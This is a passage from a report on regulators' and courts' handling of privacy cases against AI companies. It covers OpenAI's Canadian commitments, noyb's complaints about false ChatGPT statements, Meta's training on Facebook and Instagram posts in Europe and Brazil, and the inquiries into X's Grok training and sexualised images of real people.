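The filter was the main reason for the federal outcome. It detects details such as names and phone numbers in scraped pages, licensed data and users' chats, and masks them before training. OpenAI said the filter uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, and can mask a politician's home address but keep their office address.

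The filter found 98 to 99% of the personal details in a public test set of about 300,000 artificial text samples, after some training on similar samples. It wrongly flagged 3 to 6% of other text. These results are good, but OpenAI ran the tests itself on artificial text, and the offices could not inspect the filter in use. Even if the filter performed equally well on web pages, it would miss 10 to 20 million of every billion personal details. Masking a name may also fail to protect someone whom readers can identify from the rest of the passage.

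OpenAI also added web search to ChatGPT, with links to the pages used for an answer. The company can now block particular details about a public figure without blocking everything about them. It adopted retention schedules for personal data, and said that it keeps retired training datasets only as a historical benchmark for scientific integrity.

It promised further steps by fixed dates, counted from the publication of the findings.

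| Due date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Publish a blog post in English and French about its privacy practices and promote it in the Canadian media |
| 6 August 2026 | Explain the sources of training data in plainer language, and tell people without an account before their first prompt that it may train on their chats |
| 6 November 2026 | Make data exports easier to read and explain how to challenge them |
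| 6 November 2026 | Report to the offices on the controls that keep retired datasets out of model development |
| 6 November 2026 | Test a safeguard that makes models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives |

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI will also send the offices quarterly reports until it has met every commitment. All the deadlines have passed, but as of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the offices are publicly known to have confirmed that the company met them. The federal conclusion depends on these commitments, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether its conditions have been satisfied.

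### The noyb complaints

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints in Europe about false statements by ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it only by also blocking other information about the person in which the public had a legitimate interest. The more selective blocking that OpenAI described to the Canadian offices would allow it to block the date without blocking that other information, but would not make ChatGPT give the correct date.

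The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, so someone who knew him slightly might have believed it. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

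The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's DPC, according to the joint Canadian findings. noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish subsidiary did not make the relevant decisions alone. As of early December 2026, no final decision on either complaint is publicly known.

### Why a false statement is hard to correct

OpenAI could not simply look up the story about Holmen and change it, because the model had generated it and the murders may not have appeared in any text about him. Removing his data from the training set would not necessarily stop a model from generating a false story about another crime.

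Output filters are the quickest remedy. A company can add a person's details to a blocklist within days, without changing the model. But users may get around a filter by describing the person without naming them, and a filter that matches only names may also suppress correct information about other people with the same name.

Retrieval gives the model current web pages to use when it answers, and is the only one of these methods that both supplies the right fact and lets the user check it. OpenAI also uses it to handle correction requests, prompting the model to search when someone asks about the person who complained. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5-Thinking on biographies of notable people, the error rate was 1.0% with web access and 3.7% without. Results are probably worse for people with little published about them. Retrieval also fails if the web page is wrong or if the model answers without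 searching, and the Canadian offices noted that search does not always activate.

Retraining on corrected or masked data is more thorough, because it keeps the unwanted information out of the new model. But it is far too expensive to do for each request, so the person making the request has to wait for the next model. Retraining also does little about invented facts unless the developer trains the new model to respond that it has no information about a person when it has none.

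Unlearning and model editing try to avoid that wait by adjusting the weights of an existing model. Many weights contribute to any one answer, and each also contributes to others. A change that corrects the answer to one question may therefore leave the error in place when the user rewords the question, or may damage unrelated knowledge. OpenAI told the Garante that it sometimes corrected errors through further training, but told the Canadian offices that it could not make a model forget particular data. The two statements are compatible, since changing an answer is easier than proving that none of the original information remains.

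Retrieval combined with selective blocking is probably the best available remedy for a public figure. For a private individual such as Holmen, it is safer for the chatbot to decline to answer unless it has found a reliable source.

### Whether accuracy depends on the purpose

OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it uses personal data to develop models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. If accuracy were judged against that purpose, a false biography could be accurate enough as long as it read naturally. It is more reasonable to argue that different uses need different levels of accuracy. A wedding speech can exaggerate, and a short story about an invented person cannot be inaccurate about anyone. Nobody could lawfully offer a language model if every sentence it produced had to be true.

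The offices agreed that the law does not require perfect accuracy, but they also looked at what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI lets users ask ChatGPT for biographies and, with human review, use it to support decisions about jobs or loans. Users therefore need to know how reliable its statements about people are. The federal office considered the accuracy problem conditionally resolved after OpenAI added web search, published more test results and promised clearer warnings. But on one of those tests, in which the models had no web access and answered questions about people, they averaged only 41%.

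This approach protects the user better than the person described. A warning may stop an employer from relying on a false answer, but Holmen cannot control whether his neighbours read it. In its Norwegian complaint, noyb argued that a company cannot spread false information and avoid responsibility by adding a disclaimer. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had taken a similar view in 2024.

Purpose is still a sensible test if regulators judge it by the uses a company allows and can foresee. A chatbot that gives factual answers about real people would then have to meet a factual standard for those answers, even if it also writes fiction. The standard should be strictest for accusations of crime against private individuals, where an error can do great harm and the user loses little if the chatbot declines to answer.

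## Meta's training on users' posts in Europe and Brazil

Unlike OpenAI, which had no practical way to notify most of the people in its scraped training data, Meta could contact many of the people whose posts it wanted, because they had accounts with it. The company planned to start training its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe and Brazil on 26 June 2024. Ireland's DPC asked it to wait, and the European training began 11 months late. Brazil's authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop and lifted the order after two months. Both regulators eventually let Meta go ahead on the basis of legitimate interest, offering a right to object instead of asking for consent, though neither has made a final ruling on that legal basis.

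### The pause in Europe

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its large language model Llama, which outside developers can download, on public content from adults across the European Economic Area. Users received an email about a new privacy policy. Pesch describes the email as cryptic and the objection form as so well hidden that media outlets published instructions for finding it.

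On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries and asked the authorities to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. According to SpaceDaily, noyb said the new policy would let Meta use all the public and non-public data it had collected since 2007. Four days later Meta said in a statement that it would use only public content and would not train Llama on content from underage users.

Meta postponed the training after meeting the DPC on 13 June, according to the Hamburg Commissioner's press release *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (HmbBfDI, 2024). The DPC (2024) welcomed the pause the next day. Meta said it was "disappointed" because European regulators had known of the plan since March and it had already taken their comments into account. Scottish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention* also quotes Meta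 calling the delay a step backwards for European innovation.

Meta revised its plan after the EDPB had published Opinion 28/2024. On 14 April 2025 the company announced that training would start on 27 May. In a statement of 21 May, the DPC (2025) listed what Meta had changed:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025 and gave them more time to react.
- It made the objection form easier to use, available inside the apps and functional in every European country.
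- It explained how users could make all their published posts private, which also keeps the posts out of training.
- It updated its measures for removing identifiers, filtering the training data and filtering the model's output.
- It revised its legitimate interest assessment and its impact assessment.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. The Hamburg Commissioner's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (HmbBfDI, 2026) says Meta's report was still not available when its own text was finalized at the end of 2025. No published version is known as of early December 2026, so outsiders have little evidence that the safeguards work.

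### How the Cologne court applied the legitimate interest test

On 12 May 2025, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop the training, with a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. The association challenged only the use of public posts, not of users' conversations with Meta's chatbot. The court held a hearing on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

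The association (Verbraucherzentrale NRW in German) has published the judgment. Because the case was urgent, the judges made only a summary assessment. Meta had the burden of proof, but only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

The court readily accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training. The company wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts and create images, all adapted to regional customs. The court found that this aim, though commercial, was lawful and specific, and that it was not speculative because training was about to begin. It added that the lawfulness of the training did not depend on whether Meta had carried out a proper impact assessment, although a company can be fined for failing to do so.

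The association suggested that training on users' posts was unnecessary because Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with the chatbot. It also argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The court replied that nobody could meet that requirement, and that imposing it would contradict the EDPB's view that legitimate interest can support AI training. It found no sufficiently reliable alternative on the evidence available in an urgent case. Scraping the open web would have been more intrusive, since Meta's safeguards would not have worked there, and would have supplied less of the regional material Meta wanted.

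The balancing step was harder, and the court reached the same result for three groups of data by different routes.

| Data | Could people expect the training? | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes, because Meta had announced its plan on 10 June | People chose to publish the posts knowing of the plan |
| Users' own older posts | No | Users could object or make the posts private |
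| Information about people in someone else's account | Not established, and these people had no means of preventing it | The safeguards made the intrusion fairly small, and a detail that occurs only once is unlikely to reappear in an answer |

In each group the data were already public and could be found with search engines, so the court saw little risk of new social or professional harm. It recognised that the model might memorise personal data and that Meta could delete them afterwards only to a limited extent. It also gave weight to the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of becoming a leader in trustworthy AI. The court found that risks from later use of the model, such as disinformation, were not yet foreseeable enough to count, and that people could bring separate cases about them.

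The judges refused to consider other AI companies' scraping when deciding what people could reasonably expect. This is better than the approach of Canada's federal office, which took growing public awareness of AI training into account. But the court's own cut-off date has a similar weakness, because the expectation came from an announcement that Meta then withdrew and that many users probably never saw. The Hamburg Commissioner, whom the court heard as an expert authority, preferred 27 May 2025, the day the training began.

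The court's treatment of older posts is the most doubtful part of its balancing of interests. It accepted that someone who posted in 2015 could not have foreseen the training, but then relied almost entirely on the right to object. That right works for active users who read the notices, but does much less for people who have not opened the app for years, and the judgment contains no evidence of how many of them saw the notices.

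### The critics of the judgment

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) calls the judgment convincing and expects courts elsewhere in Europe to draw on it. The law firm Taylor Wessing sees opportunities for companies but warns that the ruling is no "free pass", since each company has to prove its own interest, necessity and safeguards.

Pesch calls the reasoning fundamentally flawed. Much of the court's evidence came from statements by a Meta manager that, according to two people at the hearing, did not meet the formal requirements for sworn statements. The court also relied on the DPC's one-page press release from the night before, which cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch argues that the judges could not assess the risks properly because the judgment does not mention Llama or its uses.

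The last objection is partly overstated. The court said that an unforeseeable number of people would be able to use the model, although it did not name Llama. It also reported the Hamburg Commissioner's point that Meta was developing a stand-alone model rather than improving its social networks. The criticism of the evidence is stronger. Meta's case for necessity depended on European posts making its models noticeably better for Europeans, and Pesch doubts that even Meta knew whether they would.

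### Sensitive data about other people

Passing the legitimate interest test did not settle whether Meta could use special category data, and the court had no doubt that the training dataset contained some. Under EU Court of Justice case law, a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban on processing such data if the company collects the dataset as a unit without separating the sensitive data from the rest.

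Meta relied on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. The Cologne judges accepted this for users' public posts about themselves, but not for their posts about other people. For example, a woman who mentions her brother's illness in a public post cannot waive his protection.

The court relied on *GC and Others*, the 2019 judgment on search engines, to allow the training anyway. It reasoned that the prohibition applies to untargeted AI training only after the person concerned has asked the company to remove the data. The brother would therefore have to find the post and make a request before Article 9 protected him. The judges added that a literal reading would make large-scale training impossible in Europe, and that the AI Act's legislators would have included an exception if they had thought such training was generally unlawful.

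Pesch objects that the GDPR does not allow a company to process special category data on the basis of legitimate interest, and calls this the most irritating part of the judgment. The court reasoned slightly differently, holding that the prohibition had not yet taken effect. Even so, the comparison with search engines is weak on the most important point, which is removal. A search engine can remove a page from its results after a request, but deleting a post from a training dataset does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The argument from the AI Act is also uncertain, because by its own terms the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

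The Cologne court said that judges in the main proceedings would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice. The EDPB's 2026 draft on web scraping is stricter than the court's position. It would require developers who rely on *GC and Others* to filter out sensitive data themselves instead of waiting for requests.

### Facebook and Instagram data in one dataset

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids Meta from combining personal data from Facebook and Instagram without users' consent. Meta planned to put posts from both into a single training dataset. The court decided this was not "combining" in the legal sense, because Meta would not link one person's Facebook data with the same person's Instagram data. It considered the rule to be aimed at user profiles, whereas Meta would be adding partly de-identified fragments to an unstructured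 collection.

The court acknowledged that some German scholars read the rule more broadly. Pesch does too, because the DMA is meant to stop dominant platforms from using their accumulated data to keep competitors out, and a larger training dataset may help Meta do that even without user profiles. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, while the court's reading fits the consent rule, which assumes that an individual user can agree to the combination.

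Meta supported its position with an unpublished European Commission decision on Meta's advertising model, but gave the court only an excerpt. Freshfields reads the decision as drawing a distinction that favours AI training. The court was more cautious, saying the excerpt did not settle whether "combining" always requires data about the same person.

According to Pesch's two sources, the judges said at the hearing that Meta's plan would clearly violate the DMA, and suggested that the company wait two or three months or start with only one platform. They decided the opposite the next day. This account is hard to verify because the three-page minutes do not record the discussion, and one source was involved on the consumer association's side. Judges are also free to change their minds after a hearing.

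### Hamburg's change of view and its urgency procedure

The Hamburg Commissioner supervises Meta's German office, but the DPC is the lead authority. At the Cologne hearing, according to Pesch's sources, the Commissioner abandoned his thesis that language models store no personal data. His annual report for 2025 says, more diplomatically, that the EDPB's opinion "replaces" the Hamburg theses, which had been meant to start a debate. When training began, HmbBfDI's online notice *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) described training data as "irrevocably incorporated" into models.

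The authority has changed its practice less than its theory. It still concentrates on safeguards in the finished AI system, such as filters, and considers it almost impossible for an organisation using a large language model to prove that the developer trained the model lawfully.

The new view made it easier to argue that Meta's training needed an urgent response, since lasting harm is more likely if the data stay in the model. In May 2025 the Commissioner sent Meta a letter that could have led to a temporary ban under Article 66. Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that Meta had until 26 May to reply. According to Brandstätter's *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (2025), the ban would have covered older posts by users in Germany. On 23 May noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) announced that the authority had already started an urgency procedure, but the authority said the letter only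 prepared for a possible one.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) writes that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) at first seemed to agree that legitimate interest could not cover older posts. A few days before the training began, after Meta made concessions that the Hamburg authority considered minor, the DPC unexpectedly accepted that legitimate interest could cover them.

The Commissioner dropped the procedure on 27 May, after the Cologne ruling and in agreement with the other German authorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, the reason was that a procedure for Germany alone was unsuitable for resolving differences of opinion across Europe. Yet Norway had used Article 66 against Meta in 2023 to obtain a Europe-wide decision. The timing was probably the greater obstacle, because the Cologne court had just found the training lawful and Meta would have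 relied on that judgment in any challenge to a ban.

### The Schleswig ruling and what remains open

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025 to stop Meta's training, which had begun by then. The court rejected the application on 12 August, finding that the matter was not urgent enough because SOMI had known about the plan since April and had waited too long. Pesch finds this unconvincing because SOMI was challenging an existing violation rather than a planned one, and Meta's information about the training had changed in the meantime.

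The Schleswig ruling therefore does not confirm the Cologne judgment on data protection. According to HmbBfDI, which also took part in this hearing, the judges made clear that they shared the Cologne court's view of the legal basis only to a limited extent. They left the question to the main proceedings.

The Cologne judgment is final only for the urgent application. heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that both sides can still bring main proceedings. noyb said in May 2025 that it was planning a case for the whole EU, and that Meta could face damages claims from up to 400 million users if Meta lost. As of early December 2026, no judgment in main proceedings or in a collective action over the training is publicly known.

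The Hamburg Commissioner (HmbBfDI) complains that the urgent cases made the training look legitimate, though many experts doubt that it is. The complaint is fair, because the two courts together decided much less than the headlines suggested. But the DPC's decision not to prohibit the training had at least as much influence, since the Cologne court and the Hamburg Commissioner both took it into account.

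### The suspension in Brazil

The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative after Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil, and on 2 July 2024 it ordered the company to immediately stop training on personal data. *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, explains that the authority suspected four violations of Brazil's data protection law.

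One of the Brazilian data protection authority's objections concerned the legal basis for the training. Brazilian law, like European law, recognises legitimate interest as a basis, but not for sensitive data, and photos and posts may reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality. The authority also thought that people who had posted for friends and family, often years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train on their posts.

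Transparency was another problem. Meta told European users about the change by email and in the apps, but Brazilians could learn of it only by visiting the company's privacy centre. Reaching the objection form then took eight steps, which the authority considered an obstacle to users' rights. It had already recommended changes to Meta's privacy policy in 2021.

Finally, Meta had not explained how training on children's data served their best interests, as Brazilian law requires. A month earlier, Human Rights Watch had found photos of identifiable Brazilian children in a database that developers used to build image generators.

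Meta had five working days to prove that it had complied, or it would owe 50,000 reais a day, or $8,820 according to Fortune's *Meta banned from mining data to train its AI models in Brazil* (2024). A full year of fines would have come to 18.25 million reais, about $3.2 million. Meta took in that amount roughly every ten minutes in 2024, when its revenue was about $164.5 billion. The fine alone could hardly have deterred it, but defying a regulator in a country with 102 million active Facebook users would have carried other risks, including further sanctions and damage to its reputation.

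Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, but on 10 July the authority upheld the suspension because the company had promised safeguards without giving dates or evidence that they were in place. It gave Meta five more working days to prove compliance, accepting that the company could not technically confirm a complete stop any sooner. Later that month Meta chose to suspend its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated. The order did not require this, since it concerned training.

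The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in the apps at least 30 days before the new processing began, and to provide an objection form that took fewer clicks and that non-users could also use. It would replace direct identifiers before training and protect the data against re-identification. Digital Policy Alert reports that Meta also had to exclude data from the accounts of anyone under 18.

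FPF points out that the ANPD did not say in its decision whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian posts before the suspension, what would happen to those data, or how Meta would keep children's data out. The ANPD postponed a final ruling on legitimate interest to the continuing inspection, and no such ruling is publicly known.

### What an objection can still achieve

Meta let European users object without giving the reasons that Article 21 normally requires, and objections it had confirmed in 2024 remained valid in 2025. A user who objected before 27 May 2025 could therefore keep the posts in their own account out of the training from the start.

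An objection made after Meta has trained a model applies only to future training and does not affect that model, as HmbBfDI explained to users. Just before the training began, LfDI Bremen was not sure whether a late objection would have the same effect as an early one, so its *KI* advised everyone to object immediately. Making old posts private after the training also affects only future training.

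Meta told the Cologne court that after a deletion request it would not use the data in later training, and the judges concluded that the information would gradually "fade". How much it fades depends on how Meta builds its next model. A model trained from scratch without the person's posts learns nothing from them, but if Meta continues training an existing model, some of their influence may remain. In either case, copies of an older Llama model that people have downloaded do not change.

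Even an early objection does not cover a photo or comment about the user in someone else's account. Meta stated in its explanation of the right to object, which Pesch examined in September 2025, that it might still train on information about objectors that others had posted publicly. Nobody can object on behalf of a school, company or fan page. People without an account can use a separate form for data from other sources, but it requires more detailed information and supporting documents.

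Meta says it does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. One person can thus expose what another wrote, much as users of Science of Love handed over their partners' messages in the Iruda case. In May 2025 HmbBfDI told users that they could not object to training on their conversations with the chatbot. By September, according to Pesch, Meta's objection form covered these conversations too.

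### What users gained and what Meta lost

| | Europe | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's action | A request from the DPC, followed by recommendations | A binding order with a daily fine |
| Delay | 11 months | Two months, plus at least 30 days' notice to users |
| Main gains for users | More notice, a better objection form, more protection against identification | Direct notices and a shorter route to the objection form |
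| Minors' accounts | Excluded in Meta's own announcement | Excluded as a condition for resuming |
| Adults' older posts | Available for training unless the user objected or made them private | Available for training unless the user objected |

Brazilian users gained more from a shorter dispute, partly because Meta had offered them less to begin with. Under the order, Meta notified them directly, as it had already notified Europeans in June 2024. The extra 11 months in Europe mainly led to improvements in an existing opt-out. The biggest change critics wanted was for Meta to exclude posts made before the announcement, but it did not do so in either place.

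The disputes delayed Meta, and its AI features were unavailable in Brazil for a while, but it is not known to have paid a fine in either dispute. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before the European training programme started, so the model could not benefit from the programme. It is unclear whether this put Meta at a disadvantage, because nobody outside the company can measure how much the posts contribute.

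### Whether openness was punished

Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, said that Brazil had severely punished Meta for being the only large technology company to announce such training clearly and in advance. He predicted that other companies would disclose less. Pesch, a harsh critic of the training, also gives Meta some credit. Most X users learned from another user's viral post that the company was training its chatbot Grok on their posts by default. LinkedIn reportedly began training on members' data before it updated its privacy policy.

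The facts in Brazil only partly support Lemos. Meta had published a new policy and a blog post but had not notified Brazilian users directly, and the ANPD criticised it for that. "Severely" also exaggerates a two-month suspension that ended when Meta offered Brazilians better notice and an easier way to object.

In Europe, early disclosure delayed Meta but also helped it when the consumer association sued, because the company could point to a year of consultation and to a lead authority that had chosen not to prohibit the training. LinkedIn later took the same route. According to the DPC (2025), LinkedIn disclosed its European plan in March 2025, received recommendations and intended to start training in early November.

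Lemos is right about the incentive, however. A regulator can stop training that a company has announced, but it cannot remove people's posts from a model already trained in secret. Companies therefore benefit from secrecy unless authorities treat undisclosed training more severely than announced training. The DPC had a chance to be stricter in the summer of 2024, when it learned that X had already begun to train Grok on Europeans' posts.

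## Grok in Ireland: a court application and two inquiries

Grok is a family of AI models from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the social network X offers it to users as a chatbot and image generator. On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The DPC is X's lead authority because X's European headquarters is in Dublin. It took X to court in August 2024, and X stopped using the posts within days. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025, and another in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. It had published no decision in either inquiry by early December 2026.

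### The High Court application

X trained Grok on users' posts by default. CPO Magazine reported that X introduced the opt-out setting on 16 July, ten weeks after the training started, and that some users got it later. Several consumer organisations complained and asked for interim orders against X, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The DPC discussed the training with X at length before going to court. The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024) reported the application on 6 August. The application was directed at X's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for European users' data and was renamed X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC) in April 2025.

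The DPC applied under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court for an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. It had never tried to use this power before, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X halts data processing for AI model*. By contrast, Italy's Garante had blocked Replika and ChatGPT with orders that its president issued alone. The DPC would ordinarily have to complete an inquiry and show a draft decision to the other EU authorities before imposing a lasting Europe-wide ban on a company's processing. The court route is much faster, but the DPC has to convince a judge that the matter is urgent.

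Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds heard the case on 8 August. X called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian", according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*. Its barrister nevertheless offered an undertaking, a formal promise to the court that a company can be held in contempt for breaking. X promised to stop processing the data at 10.30 the next morning and not to resume before the case returned to court in September.

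X publicly called the DPC's action "unwarranted and overbroad". In a post quoted by Quinn, a writer for the technology site DIGIT, the company said that, unlike the rest of the AI industry, it had given all users a simple control over the use of their posts. The comparison was reasonable for companies that scrape the web, which gave most people no control. But Meta had offered Europeans an objection form before its planned training, while X's users got their setting only 16 days before the end of the period the DPC complained about.

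### What X gave up

The undertaking covered personal data in the public posts of users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA). It applied to data that X had processed to train Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On this wording, the dates are when X used the posts, so a post from 2015 would be covered if X had used it then.

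X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September. The undertaking required X to delete the data and not process them again, and X's counsel told the court that it had already deleted them (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024). The court then struck out the case with both sides' consent and made no further order.

X gave up one collection of posts, and nothing in the reported terms prevented it from assembling another after 1 August. The terms were therefore narrower than the permanent end to the use of European users' data for Grok that Smalley described in *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*.

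The case ended without a fine because section 134 only allows the court to stop or restrict processing. To fine X, the DPC would have had to open an inquiry and find that the company had broken the law. The judge made no ruling because X had promised what the DPC was asking for, so there was nothing left to decide. No court considered whether X could rely on legitimate interest.

### The models already trained

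Deleting the posts did not change any model already trained on them, and the published accounts of the undertaking mention data but no models. On 12 August 2024, noyb filed complaints against X in nine countries and asked what had happened to European data already in the system. Neither X nor the DPC is publicly known to have answered. xAI released Grok-2 the next day, five days after the hearing. It published the model's weights in August 2025, so if that model was trained on the disputed posts, the company can no longer recall every copy.

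The DPC may have left the models out because regulators disagreed about whether models contain personal data. When it closed the case, it announced the request that led to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. However, the US Federal Trade Commission had already used three settlements to get models deleted without resolving that question. The DPC could have asked X for a similar promise, but it is not known whether it did.

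X lost the use of one dataset, while Meta was delayed by 11 months but could then train on users' old posts. It is hard to say which company lost more. If X's models retained what they had learned in those 12 weeks, X lost little by starting without warning.

### The inquiry into training

The DPC opened its inquiry on 11 April 2025, almost four months after the EDPB adopted its opinion. The undertaking settled what X could do with one set of posts in future, but not whether it had been allowed to use them. The DPC had said in August 2024 that it was still examining that question with other European regulators.

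The inquiry examines whether X lawfully and transparently processed publicly accessible posts by EU and EEA users to train the Grok models (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The announcement gives no start or end date, so the inquiry may extend beyond the 12 weeks in the undertaking. It covers only the part of Grok's training data that XIUC controlled.

X will probably find it hardest to show that users could expect the training. Its privacy policy had mentioned AI training since September 2023, but the EDPB's opinion warns that such a mention is not enough to create a reasonable expectation. The Cologne court relied heavily on the right to object when it let Meta train on older posts, but X's users had no setting for objecting during the first ten weeks.

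The inquiry is directed at XIUC, although xAI develops the models. The DPC could fine XIUC or order it to stop supplying posts. Ordering the deletion or retraining of a model through this inquiry would be harder, because the DPC would have to show that XIUC was also responsible for a model that xAI built.

The maximum fine is 4% of global revenue (Reuters, *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*, 2025). X and xAI had merged two weeks before the inquiry began, which may have increased X's potential fine because the whole group's turnover counts. Almost 20 months after the inquiry opened, no decision is publicly known.

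### Sexualised images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would alter photos of real people to make them appear undressed. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users did this with ordinary photos posted online, including pictures of celebrities and politicians. *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026) reports that some users asked for transparent bikinis and that Grok's replies on X were visible to everyone.

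Some of the images showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a claim by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The group extrapolated this figure from a sample of Grok's images, so it is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the images counted may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

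On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to make image requests to the @Grok account. In mid-January it said it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Chan reported in February that European authorities were not satisfied with the restrictions.

The DPC had been in contact with X since the first media reports. It notified X of a formal inquiry on 16 February and announced the inquiry the next day.

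### How data protection law applies to a generated image

A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and altering it is processing. The altered image is also personal data if people can recognise who it shows, even though what it appears to reveal is false. In the Iruda case, privacy law covered the leaked messages but not the chatbot's insults, whereas Grok's harmful output is itself information about a real person. Data protection law would not cover a sexual image of an entirely invented person, though criminal law may.

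In *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of an advertising website was a controller for the personal data in a user's advertisement, which falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photos. X could argue that its users are responsible because they choose the photo and write the request, but its position is weaker than that operator's because its service both generated and published the images.

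The Data Protection Commission (2026) named four provisions of the GDPR that the inquiry will examine:

- Article 5 (principles such as fairness and transparency): People whose photos Grok altered usually had no warning.
- Article 6 (legal basis): The people in the photos had not consented to being undressed, and it is difficult to imagine a legitimate interest that would outweigh their rights.
- Article 25 (data protection by design): Possible safeguards include a model that refuses these requests or a filter that blocks the resulting images.
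- Article 35 (impact assessment): The DPC will examine whether X properly assessed the risks before it launched the feature.

The last two are probably the easiest to prove. The DPC can check whether X had an adequate impact assessment before it launched an image editor by asking for the document and checking its date and contents, without tracing the history of any particular image. On safeguards, Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A small team does not prove a breach, but X would have to explain how a team that size could protect people on a service with tens of millions of users. Breaches of these two articles carry the lower maximum fine of 2% of turnover, so the DPC has a reason to pursue the harder questions as well.

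### The other investigations

Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is investigating both XIUC and xAI. The ICO (2026) says it will examine their legal bases, design choices and the safeguards in Grok's development and use. The Irish inquiry covers only XIUC and the Grok functions within X. The British investigation is therefore better placed to deal with the safeguards in Grok's separate app if they turn out to be different.

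Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, is examining whether X protected users from illegal content. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block the site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports one concrete change. After Ofcom raised the problem, X fixed a fault that had let accounts access some pornography without passing an age check. The fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports. In October, Ofcom then set aside the children's safety part of its case, without making findings, to focus on illegal content.

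The European Commission opened its investigation in January, according to the Law Society Gazette's *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images* (2026). The investigation is under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle considers Grok either part of X or a related system, and thinks the duty applies in both cases, though X may argue that Grok is a separate service.

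French prosecutors have used the most coercive powers. They added the images to an existing criminal investigation of X after two members of parliament contacted them, as itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reported on 2 January. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April.

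In May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if someone ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. Musk had called the original investigation, which began before the image scandal, politically motivated. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in late August.

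| Authority | Law | Case on the images announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | 2 January | With investigating judges since May |
| ICO | UK data protection law | 3 February, after confirming on 7 January that it had contacted the companies | No outcome known |
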